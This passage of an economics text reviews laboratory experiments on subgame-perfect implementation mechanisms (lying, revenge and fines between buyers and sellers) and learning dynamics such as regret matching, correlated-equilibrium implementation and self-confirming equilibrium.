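One remedy is to forbid the challenge that buyers fear. In four further sessions with 82 subjects, sellers could challenge only a report of "low", so a buyer who said "high" about a valuable good was sure to get 35. In the second half of these sessions, buyers who knew the good's value for certain lied only 7% of the time. Since the change removed only the challenge to "high", this is good evidence that fear of a wrongful challenge caused most of the lies in the earlier sessions.

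The mechanism for the 14/10 price already has this feature. But a designer can't always remove a challenge in this way. Moore called such mechanisms simple and found that, roughly speaking, they work when only one party's preferences depend on the state or when the two parties' preferences are perfectly correlated. If the designer also has to learn something about the seller, someone must be able to challenge reports in both directions.

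Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that people who write their own contract can discuss beforehand how they will play it, which might calm these fears. The subjects could not do this, so the results are better evidence about strangers who face a mechanism somebody else designed than about partners who negotiate a contract together.

### A small chance of error

In the other ten rounds, each party received a private signal of the good's value that was correct either 95% or 90% of the time. The signals were coloured balls that a computer drew from a container, so that everyone could work out the chance of an error.

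| | Value certain | Signals 95% accurate | Signals 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with a high signal says "low" | 31% | 46% | 52% |
| Seller with a high signal challenges "low" | 93% | 85% | 89% |
| Seller with a low signal challenges "low" | 5% | 21% | 19% |
| Buyer with a low signal who says "low" and faces a challenge accepts the offer | 2% | 28% | 30% |

In extra sessions with signals that were correct 99% of the time, buyers lied roughly as often as they did with 95% accuracy, although sellers with a low signal challenged a report of "low" only 10% of the time.

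The last two rows of the table fit the theory well. Suppose both parties always act honestly on their signals. A buyer with a low signal who says "low" and then faces a challenge must conclude that the seller saw a high signal. The two signals are equally reliable, so the good is equally likely to be worth 70 or 20. Its expected value is 45, so the buyer should accept the offer of 25. But then a seller with a low signal would also gain by challenging, so honest play is not an equilibrium.

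The extra lies in the first row are harder to explain, because no buyer with a high signal lies in the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues consider most plausible for selfish players. They argue that some buyers resent being challenged and would refuse the offer to get even, which would discourage sellers from challenging and so encourage buyers to lie.

However, sellers still challenged at least 85% of lies, so lying was unprofitable on average. Buyers' beliefs changed more than sellers' behaviour did. The share of buyers who expected sellers always to challenge a lie fell from 42% to 25%, and the share who expected them never to challenge the truth fell from 48% to 36%. Much of the harm from noise therefore seems to have come from making buyers less confident about what sellers would do. Forbidding challenges to "high" removed only part of the problem. With signals that were 90% accurate,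 buyers still lied 27% of the time in the second half of the sessions.

This supports the practical warning in the 2012 theorem on information perturbations. But the subjects were not playing the theorem's bad equilibrium, in which sellers never challenge.

### Buyers who punish a justified challenge

Few buyers in this experiment took revenge on a seller who had caught them lying, and revenge would have been expensive. A buyer who refused to pay 25 for a good worth 70 gave up 45 to reduce the seller's payoff by 75, or 60 cents for each dollar the seller lost. Aghion and colleagues chose the numbers with this in mind. In the mechanism for the 14/10 price, refusing the offer costs the buyer 1 and the seller 17, or only about 6 cents for each dollar.

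Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a mechanism in which revenge can cost even less. The seller first chooses between low effort, which costs 30 and produces a good worth 120 to the buyer, and high effort, which costs 120 and produces one worth 260. The buyer sees the value and announces a number a, which must be a multiple of 20 from 100 to 300. If the seller doesn't challenge the number, they trade at a price of 70 + 0.75(a − 100).

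If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 250 and can then buy the good for a + 5. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both this price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller also pays 250. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the seller makes high effort, the buyer announces 260, they trade at 190, and each earns 70. If sellers could not challenge, the buyer would always announce 100 and the seller would make low effort. The buyer would then earn 50 and the seller 40.

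The mechanism did much worse than having no mechanism. Over the first ten rounds, with 46 pairs in each, sellers made high effort only 57% of the time. Buyers then understated the value by up to 60 in 54% of cases, and sellers challenged only 26% of these small lies. When sellers did challenge a lie about a good worth 260, buyers usually refused the offer:

| Buyer's announcement | Cost to the buyer of refusing | Cost to the seller | Buyer's cost for each dollar taken from the seller | Offers refused |
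|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 15 | 745 | 2 cents | 14 of 14 |
| 220 | 35 | 725 | 5 cents | 15 of 15 |
| 200 | 55 | 705 | 8 cents | 6 of 8 |
| 100 to 180 | 75 to 155 | 685 to 605 | 11 to 26 cents | 8 of 15 |

Because of the fines and lost trades, each pair earned 7 per round on average, compared with 140 in the honest equilibrium and 90 without the mechanism. In the next ten rounds, either party could opt out of the mechanism before the seller chose an effort level. About 65% of pairs played without it, usually because the buyer had opted out.

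People's beliefs in this experiment were mostly accurate, and the main problem was their motives. After high effort, 82% of buyers thought a seller was unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240 or would never do so. Of the sellers who faced a small lie after high effort, 72% thought the buyer was unlikely to accept the offer or would never do so. The failure started at the last stage, where buyers were ready to refuse the offer. Sellers therefore did not challenge lies, and buyers could lie safely.

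Carelessness alone can't explain so many refusals. People may well make more mistakes when they lose little money by them, but someone who chooses the better option more often than not would refuse less than half the time. Fehr and colleagues also had subjects fill in a questionnaire about revenge and gratitude two weeks before the experiment. After high effort, buyers with above-average scores for vengefulness were about 28 percentage points more likely than other buyers to tell a small lie. After low effort, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

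Limited understanding still played some part. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, describe a version in which 80 subjects first received a fuller explanation of their partner's incentives and played six practice rounds against a computer that followed the subgame-perfect equilibrium. After high effort, small lies fell from 54% to 19%, and sellers challenged 72% of them, up from 26%. But buyers still refused about half of the offers that followed a justified challenge, including 15 of 20 when they had announced 240. Pairs now earned 54.5 on average, still well below the 90 they could have earned without the mechanism.

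### Why revenge favours the liar

In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) explain these results with a model of reciprocity in which each person maximises their own earnings minus ψλ times the other person's earnings. ψ is the most the person would ever pay to take one dollar from the other. λ, between 0 and 1, measures how aggrieved the person feels, which depends on how far they expect the other to push their earnings below what honest play would have given them.

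A buyer who has just paid a fine of 250 is fully aggrieved, so λ is 1. After announcing 240 for a good worth 260, this buyer refuses the offer if ψ is more than 15/745, or about 0.02. By contrast, a seller who expects a refusal loses 425 by challenging (175 given up plus a fine of 250), while the buyer loses 335. The seller would challenge out of anger only if ψ were more than 425/335, or about 1.27.

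This asymmetry arises because the buyer has already paid the fine when deciding whether to take revenge, while the seller can still avoid a fine by not challenging the buyer's report. The mechanism therefore protects a lying buyer even if buyers and sellers are equally vengeful. Fehr and colleagues prove that for any three-stage mechanism of this type in which the price depends on the value, there is some population of equally vengeful buyers and sellers in which buyers sometimes lie in every equilibrium.

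### Changing the prices and the fines

One possible solution is to make honesty more rewarding. Fehr and colleagues cut every unchallenged price by 20, which gave buyers more to lose from a challenge. After high effort, small lies fell to 16%, and sellers challenged 58% of the announcements of 240. Buyers still refused 80% of the offers that followed a justified challenge.

The change also caused a new problem, as buyers with a good worth 260 overstated its value in 38% of cases. They seem to have done this to avoid being challenged, because only 39% of buyers thought a seller would never challenge a truthful announcement, compared with 66% under the original prices. With the lower prices, honest play gives the buyer 90 and the seller only 50, so buyers may have worried that sellers would resent the unequal split.

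A smaller fine makes revenge slightly more expensive, because refusing the offer then does less damage to the seller. But it also makes lying a better way to insure against a wrongful challenge. Fehr and colleagues kept the lower prices and reduced the fine from 250 to 80. A buyer with a good worth 260 can now announce 100, pay the fine, and buy the good for 105, which leaves 260 − 105 − 80 = 75. With a fine of 250, the same lie would leave the buyer with −95. An honest announcement yields 90 if the seller accepts it, but −80 if the seller challenges it and the buyer refuses the offer. Lying therefore has the higher expected payoff if the buyer thinks there is more than a 9% chance of a wrongful challenge.

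Buyers took up this insurance in 41% of cases after high effort. Sellers challenged all of these lies, and the buyers almost always accepted the offer. Buyers who told small lies still refused 9 of 16 offers. The designer thus faces a trade-off, because a large fine makes revenge cheap relative to the damage it does, while a small fine lets a frightened buyer lie and pay the penalty.

Another version prevented sellers from challenging true announcements. This rule would not work outside the laboratory, since a designer who could enforce it would already know the good's value, but it helps to separate buyers' fear of being challenged when truthful from their wish to retaliate. Buyers with a good worth 260 stopped overstating its value, so this fear had been the main reason for those overstatements. Yet buyers who told small lies still refused 87% of the offers after a challenge, so the wish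 to retaliate remained.

### Giving the seller a reason to be angry

Fehr and colleagues designed a mechanism that makes use of resentment instead of trying to prevent it. The buyer and seller announce the value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at the price for that value. If they disagree, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge the buyer. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine and receives the usual offer.

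This seller has already paid a fine, just like a buyer who is deciding whether to refuse an offer. The seller can no longer avoid the fine by keeping quiet, and one who told the truth has good reason to feel aggrieved. With the original prices and fines of 250, a seller who expects a refusal now gives up only 175 by challenging an announcement of 240, and still costs the buyer 335. The value of ψ above which the seller challenges therefore falls from 1.27 to 0.52. If the buyer accepts the offer, the seller gets the buyer's fine, which makes up for the one the seller paid.

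Fehr and colleagues report that the new mechanism achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. Even in the first ten rounds, sellers made high effort 70% of the time, and about three quarters of both buyers and sellers then announced the true value. In 53 disagreements, the buyer had understated the value. Sellers challenged in 50 of these, and buyers accepted 37 of the offers. Under the original rules, buyers had refused most such offers.

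Subjects still lost a good deal of money at this stage. Another 131 disagreements had other causes, such as the buyer telling the truth when the seller had not. Sellers issued a challenge in 69 of these cases, and buyers refused in all but six.

The new mechanism also has a theoretical weakness, because a seller who contradicts a lying buyer must first pay a fine, which gives the seller some reason to go along with the lie. In an example constructed by Fehr and colleagues, two vengeful people can both understate the value in equilibrium, although the original mechanism would have made the buyer honest. The new mechanism has a good equilibrium in more populations than the old one, but it doesn't always rule out bad equilibria.

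### Reporting before hearing the other side

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, also have people report at the same time, but for a different reason. Their two-stage mechanisms fully implement any social choice function under initial rationalizability. That assumption is too weak to make the three-stage mechanism work, because a seller surprised by a lie could decide that the buyer was irrational.

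A small mechanism for the 14/10 price shows how simultaneous reports can avoid this problem:

1. The buyer and the seller report the quality at the same time. If they agree, they trade at 14 for high quality or 10 for low quality.
2. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 15 and then chooses between buying the good for 6 and a free coin flip for it. As in the three-stage mechanism, buying is better if quality is high, and the coin flip is better if it is low.
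3. If the buyer's choice supports the seller's report, the seller receives the fine. Otherwise the seller also pays a fine of 15.

If the buyer makes the better choice at the second stage, the seller's payoffs are:

| | Seller tells the truth | Seller lies |
|---|---|---|
| Quality is high, buyer says "high" | 14 | −9 |
| Quality is high, buyer says "low" | 21 | 10 |
| Quality is low, buyer says "low" | 10 | −15 |
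| Quality is low, buyer says "high" | 15 | 14 |

Honesty is better for the seller in every row, so the seller doesn't have to predict the buyer's report. The seller only has to expect the buyer to make the better choice after a disagreement, and reports before seeing the buyer do anything that might weaken that expectation. A buyer who correctly expects the seller to be honest gets 0 by telling the truth, but would get −7 by lying if quality is high and −10 if it is low.

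If the buyer knows the quality and only the seller is unsure, honesty is also the seller's best choice as long as the chance of a wrong signal is less than 1 in 24. The closest comparison is in the last row, where honesty is better by 1, but the seller can lose as much as 23 by mistakenly reporting "low".

If the buyer is also unsure, the empty threat to refuse the good could become credible again, because the 2012 theorem also applies to this small mechanism. Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information, but for a goal like this one, that robustness cannot cover every small doubt the theorem allows.

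Revenge is another possible weakness. In the small mechanism, a buyer who has lied about a high-quality good can choose the coin flip out of spite, which costs the buyer 1 and the seller 36. Whether buyers would do this may depend on how they see the seller. In the small mechanism, the seller contradicts the lie just by answering a question truthfully, while in the three-stage mechanism the seller has to accuse the buyer.

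In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a simultaneous-report mechanism performed well at getting people to tell the truth, whether or not they knew the facts for certain. It also led to efficient investment when both parties could invest beforehand. It produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than various mechanisms other economists had proposed. Subjects were willing to use it when they had the choice, whereas most pairs had opted out of the mechanism with a fine of 250.

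## Learning agents in simultaneous mechanisms

The subjects in these experiments read the rules and tried to predict their partners. Agents can also learn without predicting anything, by sending messages, seeing what they earn, and shifting towards messages that would have earned more. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* points out that Pluribus, a program that beat the best professionals at no-limit Texas hold 'em poker, used a variant of one such learning rule.

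Suppose learning agents play the same simultaneous mechanism repeatedly, the state never changes, and the designer carries out the outcome every time. The designer then needs to know where the learning leads and how long it takes. Speed matters because agents who learn by trial and error actually pay the off-path penalties until they learn to avoid them.

### Why learning need not lead to Nash equilibrium

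Under most simple learning rules, an agent reacts to its own payoffs and to what the others do, but not to the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled. They prove that no smooth uncoupled rule always leads to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium.

In one of their examples, three players each choose between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time. Suppose some uncoupled rule always led to equilibrium in this game and all similar ones.

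1. Change slightly what player 3 earns from one kind of mismatch. Player 1's choices have to leave player 3 indifferent, so in the new equilibrium player 1 picks the first action, say, 51% of the time. The other two stay at 50%.
2. In the new game, player 1 must therefore stay at 51% when the others are at 50%.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and the rule ignores player 3's. So player 1 also stays at 51% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%.
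4. The same argument applies to the other two, so no player corrects their own small departures from equilibrium. But the equilibrium can be stable only if at least one of them does.

Agents with complete information could use a rule that accounts for the others' payoffs, but they would then do much of the strategic reasoning that learning was supposed to replace.

Uncoupled rules can still reach equilibrium in some families of games, including those that players can solve by eliminating dominated strategies, such as Abreu and Matsushima's. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell also show that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find a pure-strategy equilibrium, if there is one. This search could take very long when there are many messages.

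### Two kinds of regret

Simple rules can, however, lead to correlated equilibrium. Imagine a referee who draws a message for each agent from a joint distribution ψ and tells each agent only their own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. If u_i(m) is agent i's payoff when the agents send messages m, this means that for every agent i and every pair of messages a and b,

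Σ ψ(m) [u_i(b, m_−i) − u_i(m)] ≤ 0,

where the sum covers all m in which agent i sends a, and m_−i stands for the others' messages. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' messages are independent. Learning agents need no referee, because the history they have all seen can coordinate them.

Now let ψ(m) be the share of past rounds in which the agents sent m. The left-hand side is then agent i's conditional regret, the average amount per round that i would have gained by sending b instead of a every time i sent a. Past play is therefore close to a correlated equilibrium exactly when no agent has much conditional regret.

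*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduces a learning rule called regret matching. An agent who has just sent message *a* switches to message *b* with a probability proportional to the regret for not having sent *b* instead of *a*, and otherwise sends *a* again. If all agents follow this rule, the frequencies of their messages converge to the set of correlated equilibria. The agents need to know their own payoffs and the others' past messages, but not the others' preferences. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, also by Hart and Mas-Colell, extends the result to agents who see only the payoffs they receive.

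Each agent must have some chance of staying put, because otherwise two agents who want to match but start out mismatched could both switch in every round and never match.

Unconditional regret is a simpler measure that compares an agent's average payoff with what they would have earned by sending one fixed message in every round. The following game shows why this is a weaker test. Two agents each send A, B or C, and the table gives the payoff of the agent who picks the row. The other agent's payoffs follow the same pattern.

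| | Other sends A | Other sends B | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Send A** | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| **Send B** | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Send C** | −1 | −1 | −11 |

Suppose both agents send A, then B, then C in successive rounds, and repeat this cycle. Each earns (10 + 10 − 11)/3 = 3 on average. Always sending A or always sending B would have earned 0, and always sending C would have earned less. So neither agent has unconditional regret, even though C is strictly dominated by a coin flip between A and B.

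In the rounds where the agent sent C, sending A would have earned them 0 instead of −11, so conditional regret detects the mistake. Economists call a pattern that passes only the unconditional test a coarse correlated equilibrium. It satisfies the inequality above when the sum covers all messages m, but not necessarily when it covers only those in which agent i sends a. A mechanism whose correlated equilibria all give the right outcome may still have coarse correlated equilibria that don't.

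The simpler rule has one advantage, which is that an agent who matches unconditional regrets ends up with none whatever the other agents do. The 2000 theorem on regret matching, by contrast, assumes that everyone follows the rule. Hart and Mas-Colell acknowledge that an opponent who knows an agent is using regret matching could keep that agent's conditional regrets positive, and they give a more complicated rule that removes this weakness.

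### A mechanism for agents who match regrets

In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Soumen Banerjee, Yi-Chun Chen and Yifei Sun show that a designer who can use lotteries and payments can fully implement a social choice function in correlated equilibrium if and only if it is Maskin monotonic. Monotonicity is necessary because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so Maskin's argument still applies. They prove sufficiency by constructing a finite mechanism for two or more agents.

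Each agent describes the whole state twice, once as a claim, which can decide the outcome, and once as a check report, which the designer uses to test claims. A check report contradicts a claim if it assigns some agent a type that would make that agent a whistle-blower against the claim.

Much as in Chen and colleagues' finite mechanism for monotonic goals, the designer picks two agents at random, i and j, who may be the same person. The designer carries out the goal for i's claim unless j's check report of their own type contradicts it. A contradiction counts as a challenge, and j then usually gets the test outcome.

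After a challenge, the designer will with small probability instead run a dictator lottery, which depends only on one randomly chosen agent's check report of their own type. For example, a buyer who reports a value of 20 must buy at 15, while one who reports 12 does not trade. These lotteries give agents a strict incentive to report their own type honestly whenever a challenge is possible.

Three penalties complete the mechanism. In the table, η is larger than anything an agent could gain by changing the outcome.

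| Size | An agent pays if |
|---|---|
| 2η | another agent challenges their claim |
| η | another agent's check report about them contradicts their claim |
| As small as the designer likes | another agent challenges their own claim, and this agent's check report gives that agent a different type from the one they gave themselves |
| As small as the designer likes | another agent does not challenge their own claim, but this agent's check report about them contradicts it |

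The last two rows describe one penalty, which keeps agents honest about each other's types.

In the committee example, the right outcome in state 2 is the library, but Ben prefers the pool, so he would like to claim state 1. If he does, Carla challenges him, because she prefers the library to the pool and can get it with an honest check report of her ranking. Ben then pays the largest penalty, 2η, which is more than the pool could be worth to him, so he would have done better to claim state 2.

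This reasoning also works in a correlated equilibrium, where Ben may be unsure what the others will send. Whenever he makes the false claim, Carla's best check report is honest, so he can expect a challenge.

The case is harder when the only possible whistle-blower is the agent who made the false claim. This agent might prefer the lie's outcome to the truth's, and the test outcome to both. It would then lie in its claim and challenge that claim with an honest check report. The smallest penalty gives the other agents a reason to report this agent's type correctly. Their check reports then contradict the false claim, and the agent pays η. In equilibrium, every claim therefore leads to the right outcome and nobody pays anything.

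The printed proof has two slips that seem easy to repair. It relies on a betting rule that the mechanism, as stated, doesn't include, but the last row of the table can replace that rule. It also assumes that an agent who switches to the truth pays η at most once. With three or more agents, several others could misreport that agent's type, and the agent would pay η for each of them. Setting the largest penalty at (n + 1)η, where n is the number of agents, would fix this.

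### The trade simulation

Banerjee and colleagues tested the mechanism on a simulated buyer and seller. The buyer values the good at 12 or 20, and the seller's cost is 2 or 8. The goal is to trade one unit at a price of 6 if the value is 12 and the cost is 2, and at 10 otherwise. In the simulation the true value was 12 and the true cost was 8, so the right price was 10. Both agents started by choosing messages at random.

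| Mechanism | Rounds until play settled on the right messages |
|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism | about 200 |
| The finite mechanism for monotonic goals by Chen and colleagues | typically 2,500 or more |
| A version of that mechanism in the spirit of Abreu and Matsushima, which runs its dictator lotteries with a small probability in every round | about 5,000 |

The slower mechanisms also led to larger penalty payments along the way. Banerjee and colleagues give no figures for how much these times vary from run to run.

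The theorem does not fully explain this success, because it concerns correlated equilibrium, while the displayed learning rule guarantees only coarse correlated equilibrium. The rule uses unconditional regret, meaning that it compares each message with the agent's whole past play. Once both agents keep repeating their messages without regret, they are in a Nash equilibrium, so the difference no longer matters. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that agents who follow this rule will reach that point.

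The simulated state is also an easy one, because only the claim that the value is 12 and the cost is 2 leads to a wrong price, and a seller whose cost is 8 can challenge it. That seller loses 2 at a price of 6, but only 1 under the test outcome, which is half a unit for 3. A seller whose cost was really 2 would not want the test outcome.

In other states the goal is not even monotonic. Suppose the true value is 20 and the cost is 2, so the price should be 10, but the agents claim a value of 12 and a cost of 2, which gives a price of 6. Only the buyer's type differs, so the buyer would have to be the whistle-blower. If the test outcome is a quantity q for a payment p, it has to satisfy two conditions:

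- A buyer with a value of 12 must not prefer it: 12q − p ≤ 12 − 6 = 6.
- A buyer with a value of 20 must prefer it: 20q − p > 20 − 6 = 14.

Subtracting gives 8q > 8, so the buyer would need more than the one unit there is. The same problem ruled out the 14/10 price goal. It also arises when the value is 12 and the cost is 2 but the agents claim a cost of 8, because the seller's conditions then give 6q > 6.

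The mechanism therefore has a bad equilibrium whenever the true cost is 2. The buyer claims a state with a price of 6, the seller claims one with a price of 10, and neither claim can be challenged. The price then depends on whose claim the designer picks. If the value is 12, no equilibrium gives the right price of 6 every time, because the seller can always claim a cost of 8 without penalty.

As with the 14/10 goal, trading 0.99 units instead of one would make the goal monotonic. But a buyer with a value of 20 might then gain only 0.04 by challenging the false price of 6, whereas the seller in the simulated state gained 1 by challenging. Since the learning rule responds to the size of past gains, agents would probably need far more than 200 rounds to learn to make a challenge that gains so little.

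None of this contradicts the theorem, which covers only monotonic goals. The simulation shows that two simple learners can quickly find the right outcome in one favourable state, but it provides little evidence about how the three mechanisms compare in general.

### Agents who drift towards better messages

Other economists have studied agents with even less memory. In better-response dynamics, agents occasionally get a chance to change their message, and may switch to any message that does at least as well against what the others are currently sending. Cabrales (1996), in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information*, applied this idea to the canonical mechanism with its integer game. The dynamics reach a desired outcome with probability one and then stay there, provided that three conditions hold:

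- The goal satisfies the strict form of monotonicity that rationalizable implementation also requires.
- The designer can punish any one agent without harming the others.
- Nobody prefers another agent's favourite outcome to the goal's outcome.

This partly answers Jackson's objection that we can't predict what agents would do in an integer game. According to Cabrales, the game helps them learn. When agents disagree, at least one of them always wants to change their message, and that agent can report the true state without lowering their payoff. Sooner or later, all the agents happen to report the truth at the same time.

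Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, looked for the exact limits of this approach. Their necessary condition, quasimonotonicity, differs from Maskin's only in how it treats indifference. It requires that whenever the desired outcome changes, some agent has a test outcome that is strictly worse than the goal's outcome if the report is true and at least as good if it is false. The two conditions coincide when agents are never indifferent, and also when preferences are continuous, as they usually are when money is available. The 14/10 price goal fails quasimonotonicity too, because the buyer's conditions again require a quantity above one.

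With three or more agents, quasimonotonicity is sufficient if the designer can also give each agent something strictly worse than the goal's outcome. The committee example shows why this punishment matters. In state 1, if Ben alone requests the park, the original mechanism still selects the pool. He loses nothing by dissenting, so he will sometimes do so, and Ana can then dissent too and start an integer game. Honest agreement therefore doesn't last, even though it is a Nash equilibrium. The official has to punish lone dissenters to prevent this, but Ana already ranks the pool last, so punishing her would require a fine.

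Cabrales and Serrano also replace the integer game with a modulo game. Random play in the modulo game created bad Nash equilibria, but these agents don't stay in them, because from any disagreement there is some chance that they will all switch to the truth at once. The theorem establishes where play ends up but not how long it takes to get there. In a 2003 experiment by Cabrales and two colleagues, a similar mechanism gave the right outcome 80% of the time, but it did much worse when the designer could not punish every agent.

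The regret-matching mechanism works for two agents, but these results need at least three. They don't require money, though, if other punishments are available. Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Stochastically stable implementation*, show one way to avoid the monotonicity requirement. If there are at least five agents who occasionally make mistakes, and all mistakes are equally likely, a designer can implement any efficient goal that guarantees everyone a small minimum of every good.

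Mechanisms that rely on dominated strategies do less well. Cabrales studied Abreu and Matsushima's 1994 mechanism, which implements any goal exactly by eliminating weakly dominated strategies. Learners reach the right outcome but don't stay there, because they drift among messages that are equally good in equilibrium until honesty is no longer in their interest.

Their approximate mechanism avoids this problem in principle, since it relies only on strict dominance. But the closer it comes to the goal, the less agents gain by being honest. In the version for the 14/10 price, honesty could gain an agent as little as 0.01 when the chance of a test is 5%, and as little as 0.002 when it is 1%. An agent who ignores gains below 0.005 would still learn to be honest in the first case, but might not in the second.

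### Mechanisms that are easier to learn

A designer can also choose rules that help agents learn. Suppose two agents each name a number, and each agent's best reply is 5 plus half the other's number. The only equilibrium is for both to name 10. If they start at 0 and keep giving best replies, they move to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on towards 10. If each agent's best reply is instead 30 minus twice the other's number, the equilibrium is still 10, but agents who start at 11 move to 8, 14, 2 and 26, getting further from 10 each time.

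The first game is supermodular, meaning an agent has more reason to choose a high number when the others do. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) show in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that the Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria and rationalizable strategies of such games all have the same highest and lowest points. Regret-matching agents must therefore reach the Nash equilibrium if there is only one.

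Supermodularity also seems to help people converge to equilibrium. In *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, Chen and Gazzale (2004) tested a game from the literature on externalities, which are costs or benefits that one person's actions impose on others, and varied how close it was to being supermodular. Play converged significantly better in supermodular and nearly supermodular versions than in those far below the threshold for supermodularity, but there was no significant difference between versions just below the threshold and those at it. A designer may therefore not need to meet the condition exactly.

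Experiments on public goods also support this. Cabrales and Serrano report that laboratory studies in 1996 and 1998 confirmed theoretical predictions about when the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, a scheme for funding public goods, is stable. However, supermodularity doesn't let a designer achieve more goals. They point out that a goal implemented by a supermodular mechanism must still be quasimonotonic if agents follow better-response dynamics.

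### Agents who look ahead

The learners described so far care only about the current round. Agents who look ahead may accept a loss now to influence later rounds, which changes the condition a designer's goal must meet. Mezzetti and Renou (2015), in *Repeated Nash Implementation*, study agents who play repeatedly while the state changes at random. All the agents see the state in each period, and the designer can adapt the rules to what they said earlier. To be implementable, a goal must satisfy dynamic monotonicity, which is also nearly sufficient. This condition is the same as Maskin monotonicity with one period and weaker with any larger finite number, so repetition makes the designer's task easier.

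The 14/10 price goal, for example, cannot be achieved in a single period, but Mezzetti and Renou achieve it over two periods when the buyer dislikes risk and high and low quality are equally likely in each. Suppose the parties plan to say "low" in both periods whatever the quality. The seller can object in the first period, which leaves the first price at 10 but fixes the second at 11. Objecting benefits a seller who expects another false report of "low" and a price of 10, but not one who expects honest reports in the second period, when the price would be 12 on average.

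The buyer's dislike of risk makes another kind of test possible. If two buyers both report "low" but one actually has a high-quality good, that buyer is 4 better off than the other, so paying 1 more today hurts less. The designer can therefore offer a second-period reward that is worth paying 1 more for today only if the buyer's report is false. With a single period, the designer has no later reward to offer.

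Repetition can also make collusion easier. If play never ends and the agents are patient enough, the designer can achieve a goal only if it is weakly efficient for them, meaning that they could not all do better by jointly misreporting the states. Otherwise the long-run gains from collusion outweigh any reward for exposing it. This requirement does not apply if the agents are impatient or meet a limited number of times.

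The simulated buyer and seller faced a state that never changed. For that case, Mezzetti and Renou cite Kalai and Ledyard's 1998 result that, if play never ends, a designer can implement any social choice function in dominant strategies from some point on, although that point may be far in the future.

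## Learning agents in sequential mechanisms

In a simultaneous mechanism, an agent who sees everyone's messages can work out what a different message would have earned, and regret matching uses this calculation. The seller in the three-stage mechanism for the 14/10 price goal can't always do this. The seller's decision whether to let a report of "low" pass depends on whether the buyer would accept the offer, but letting it pass ends the round before anyone finds out.

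When the mechanism works, agents who learn from experience get the least practice at the two decisions that keep the buyer honest. If the quality is high and the buyer truthfully says "high", the seller doesn't have to decide whether to challenge, and the buyer doesn't have to respond to a challenge.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined the kind of equilibrium that such learning can lead to. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to their beliefs about the others. These beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium, but may be wrong about decisions that play never reaches.

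Suppose the quality is high, the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. The parties behave the same way in the bad Nash equilibrium, but there the buyer would refuse the offer after a challenge. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the buyer can be willing to accept it. The seller only has to believe that acceptance is less likely than 12/17, or about 71%. The seller expects 10 in every round and gets 10, so nothing contradicts this belief. The buyer gets 4 and knows from the rules that saying "high" would give 0.

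The opposite mistake can also persist. With a larger fine, a buyer with a low-quality good may always say "high" for fear that saying "low" would be wrongly challenged. Like the habitual liars in the Melbourne experiment, the buyer then never finds out whether that fear is justified.

*Learning and Equilibrium* (2009), a later review by the same two economists, notes that agents learning in games with several stages can therefore settle on outcomes that are not even Nash equilibria. Whether they do depends on how often they try something new and what they have learned by the time they stop.

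### Sellers give up before buyers learn

To see how learning could lead to the bad outcome, suppose quality is always high and large groups of buyers and sellers meet in random pairs. Assume for now that buyers always say "low". Let c be the share of sellers who challenge, and a the share of buyers who would accept the offer.

As before, the seller gets 10 by letting the report pass, while a challenge gives the seller 15 if the buyer accepts and −2 if not. The seller's average gain from challenging is therefore 5a − 12(1 − a) = 17a − 12. Accepting is better for the buyer by only 1, and only after a challenge, so the buyer's average gain from being willing to accept is c.

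A standard model of learning, the replicator dynamics, assumes that a strategy spreads in proportion to how much more it earns than the average. The two shares then change at these rates:

- sellers who challenge: c(1 − c)(17a − 12)
- buyers who would accept: a(1 − a)c

If half of the sellers challenge and half of the buyers would accept, a seller loses 3.5 on average by challenging, while a buyer gains 0.5 on average by being willing to accept. Sellers therefore give up challenging much faster than buyers learn to accept. As challenges become rarer, the buyers' gain from accepting shrinks, and their learning slows to a halt.

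We can calculate where this ends because (1 − c)/[a¹²(1 − a)⁵] stays constant. If a and c both start at one half, the share of buyers who would accept rises only to about 56%, and challenges die out. Buyers also have no reason to become honest along the way, because lying initially earns them 1.25 on average, compared with 0 for honesty, and it earns them more as challenges become rarer.

The starting point matters a great deal:

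| Buyers who would accept at the start | Share of sellers who must challenge at the start for challenges to survive |
|---|---|
| 40% | more than 96% |
| 50% | more than 77% |
| 60% | more than 34% |
| 71% or more | any share above zero |

Even with favorable starting conditions, the mechanism can appear to fail for a while. If 80% of sellers challenge at first and half of the buyers would accept, the share of sellers who challenge falls to about 12%, then recovers once enough buyers have learned to accept. A designer who judged the mechanism at its low point would wrongly conclude that it didn't work, and a small group of sellers might stop challenging altogether before the recovery began.

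### Noise and drift

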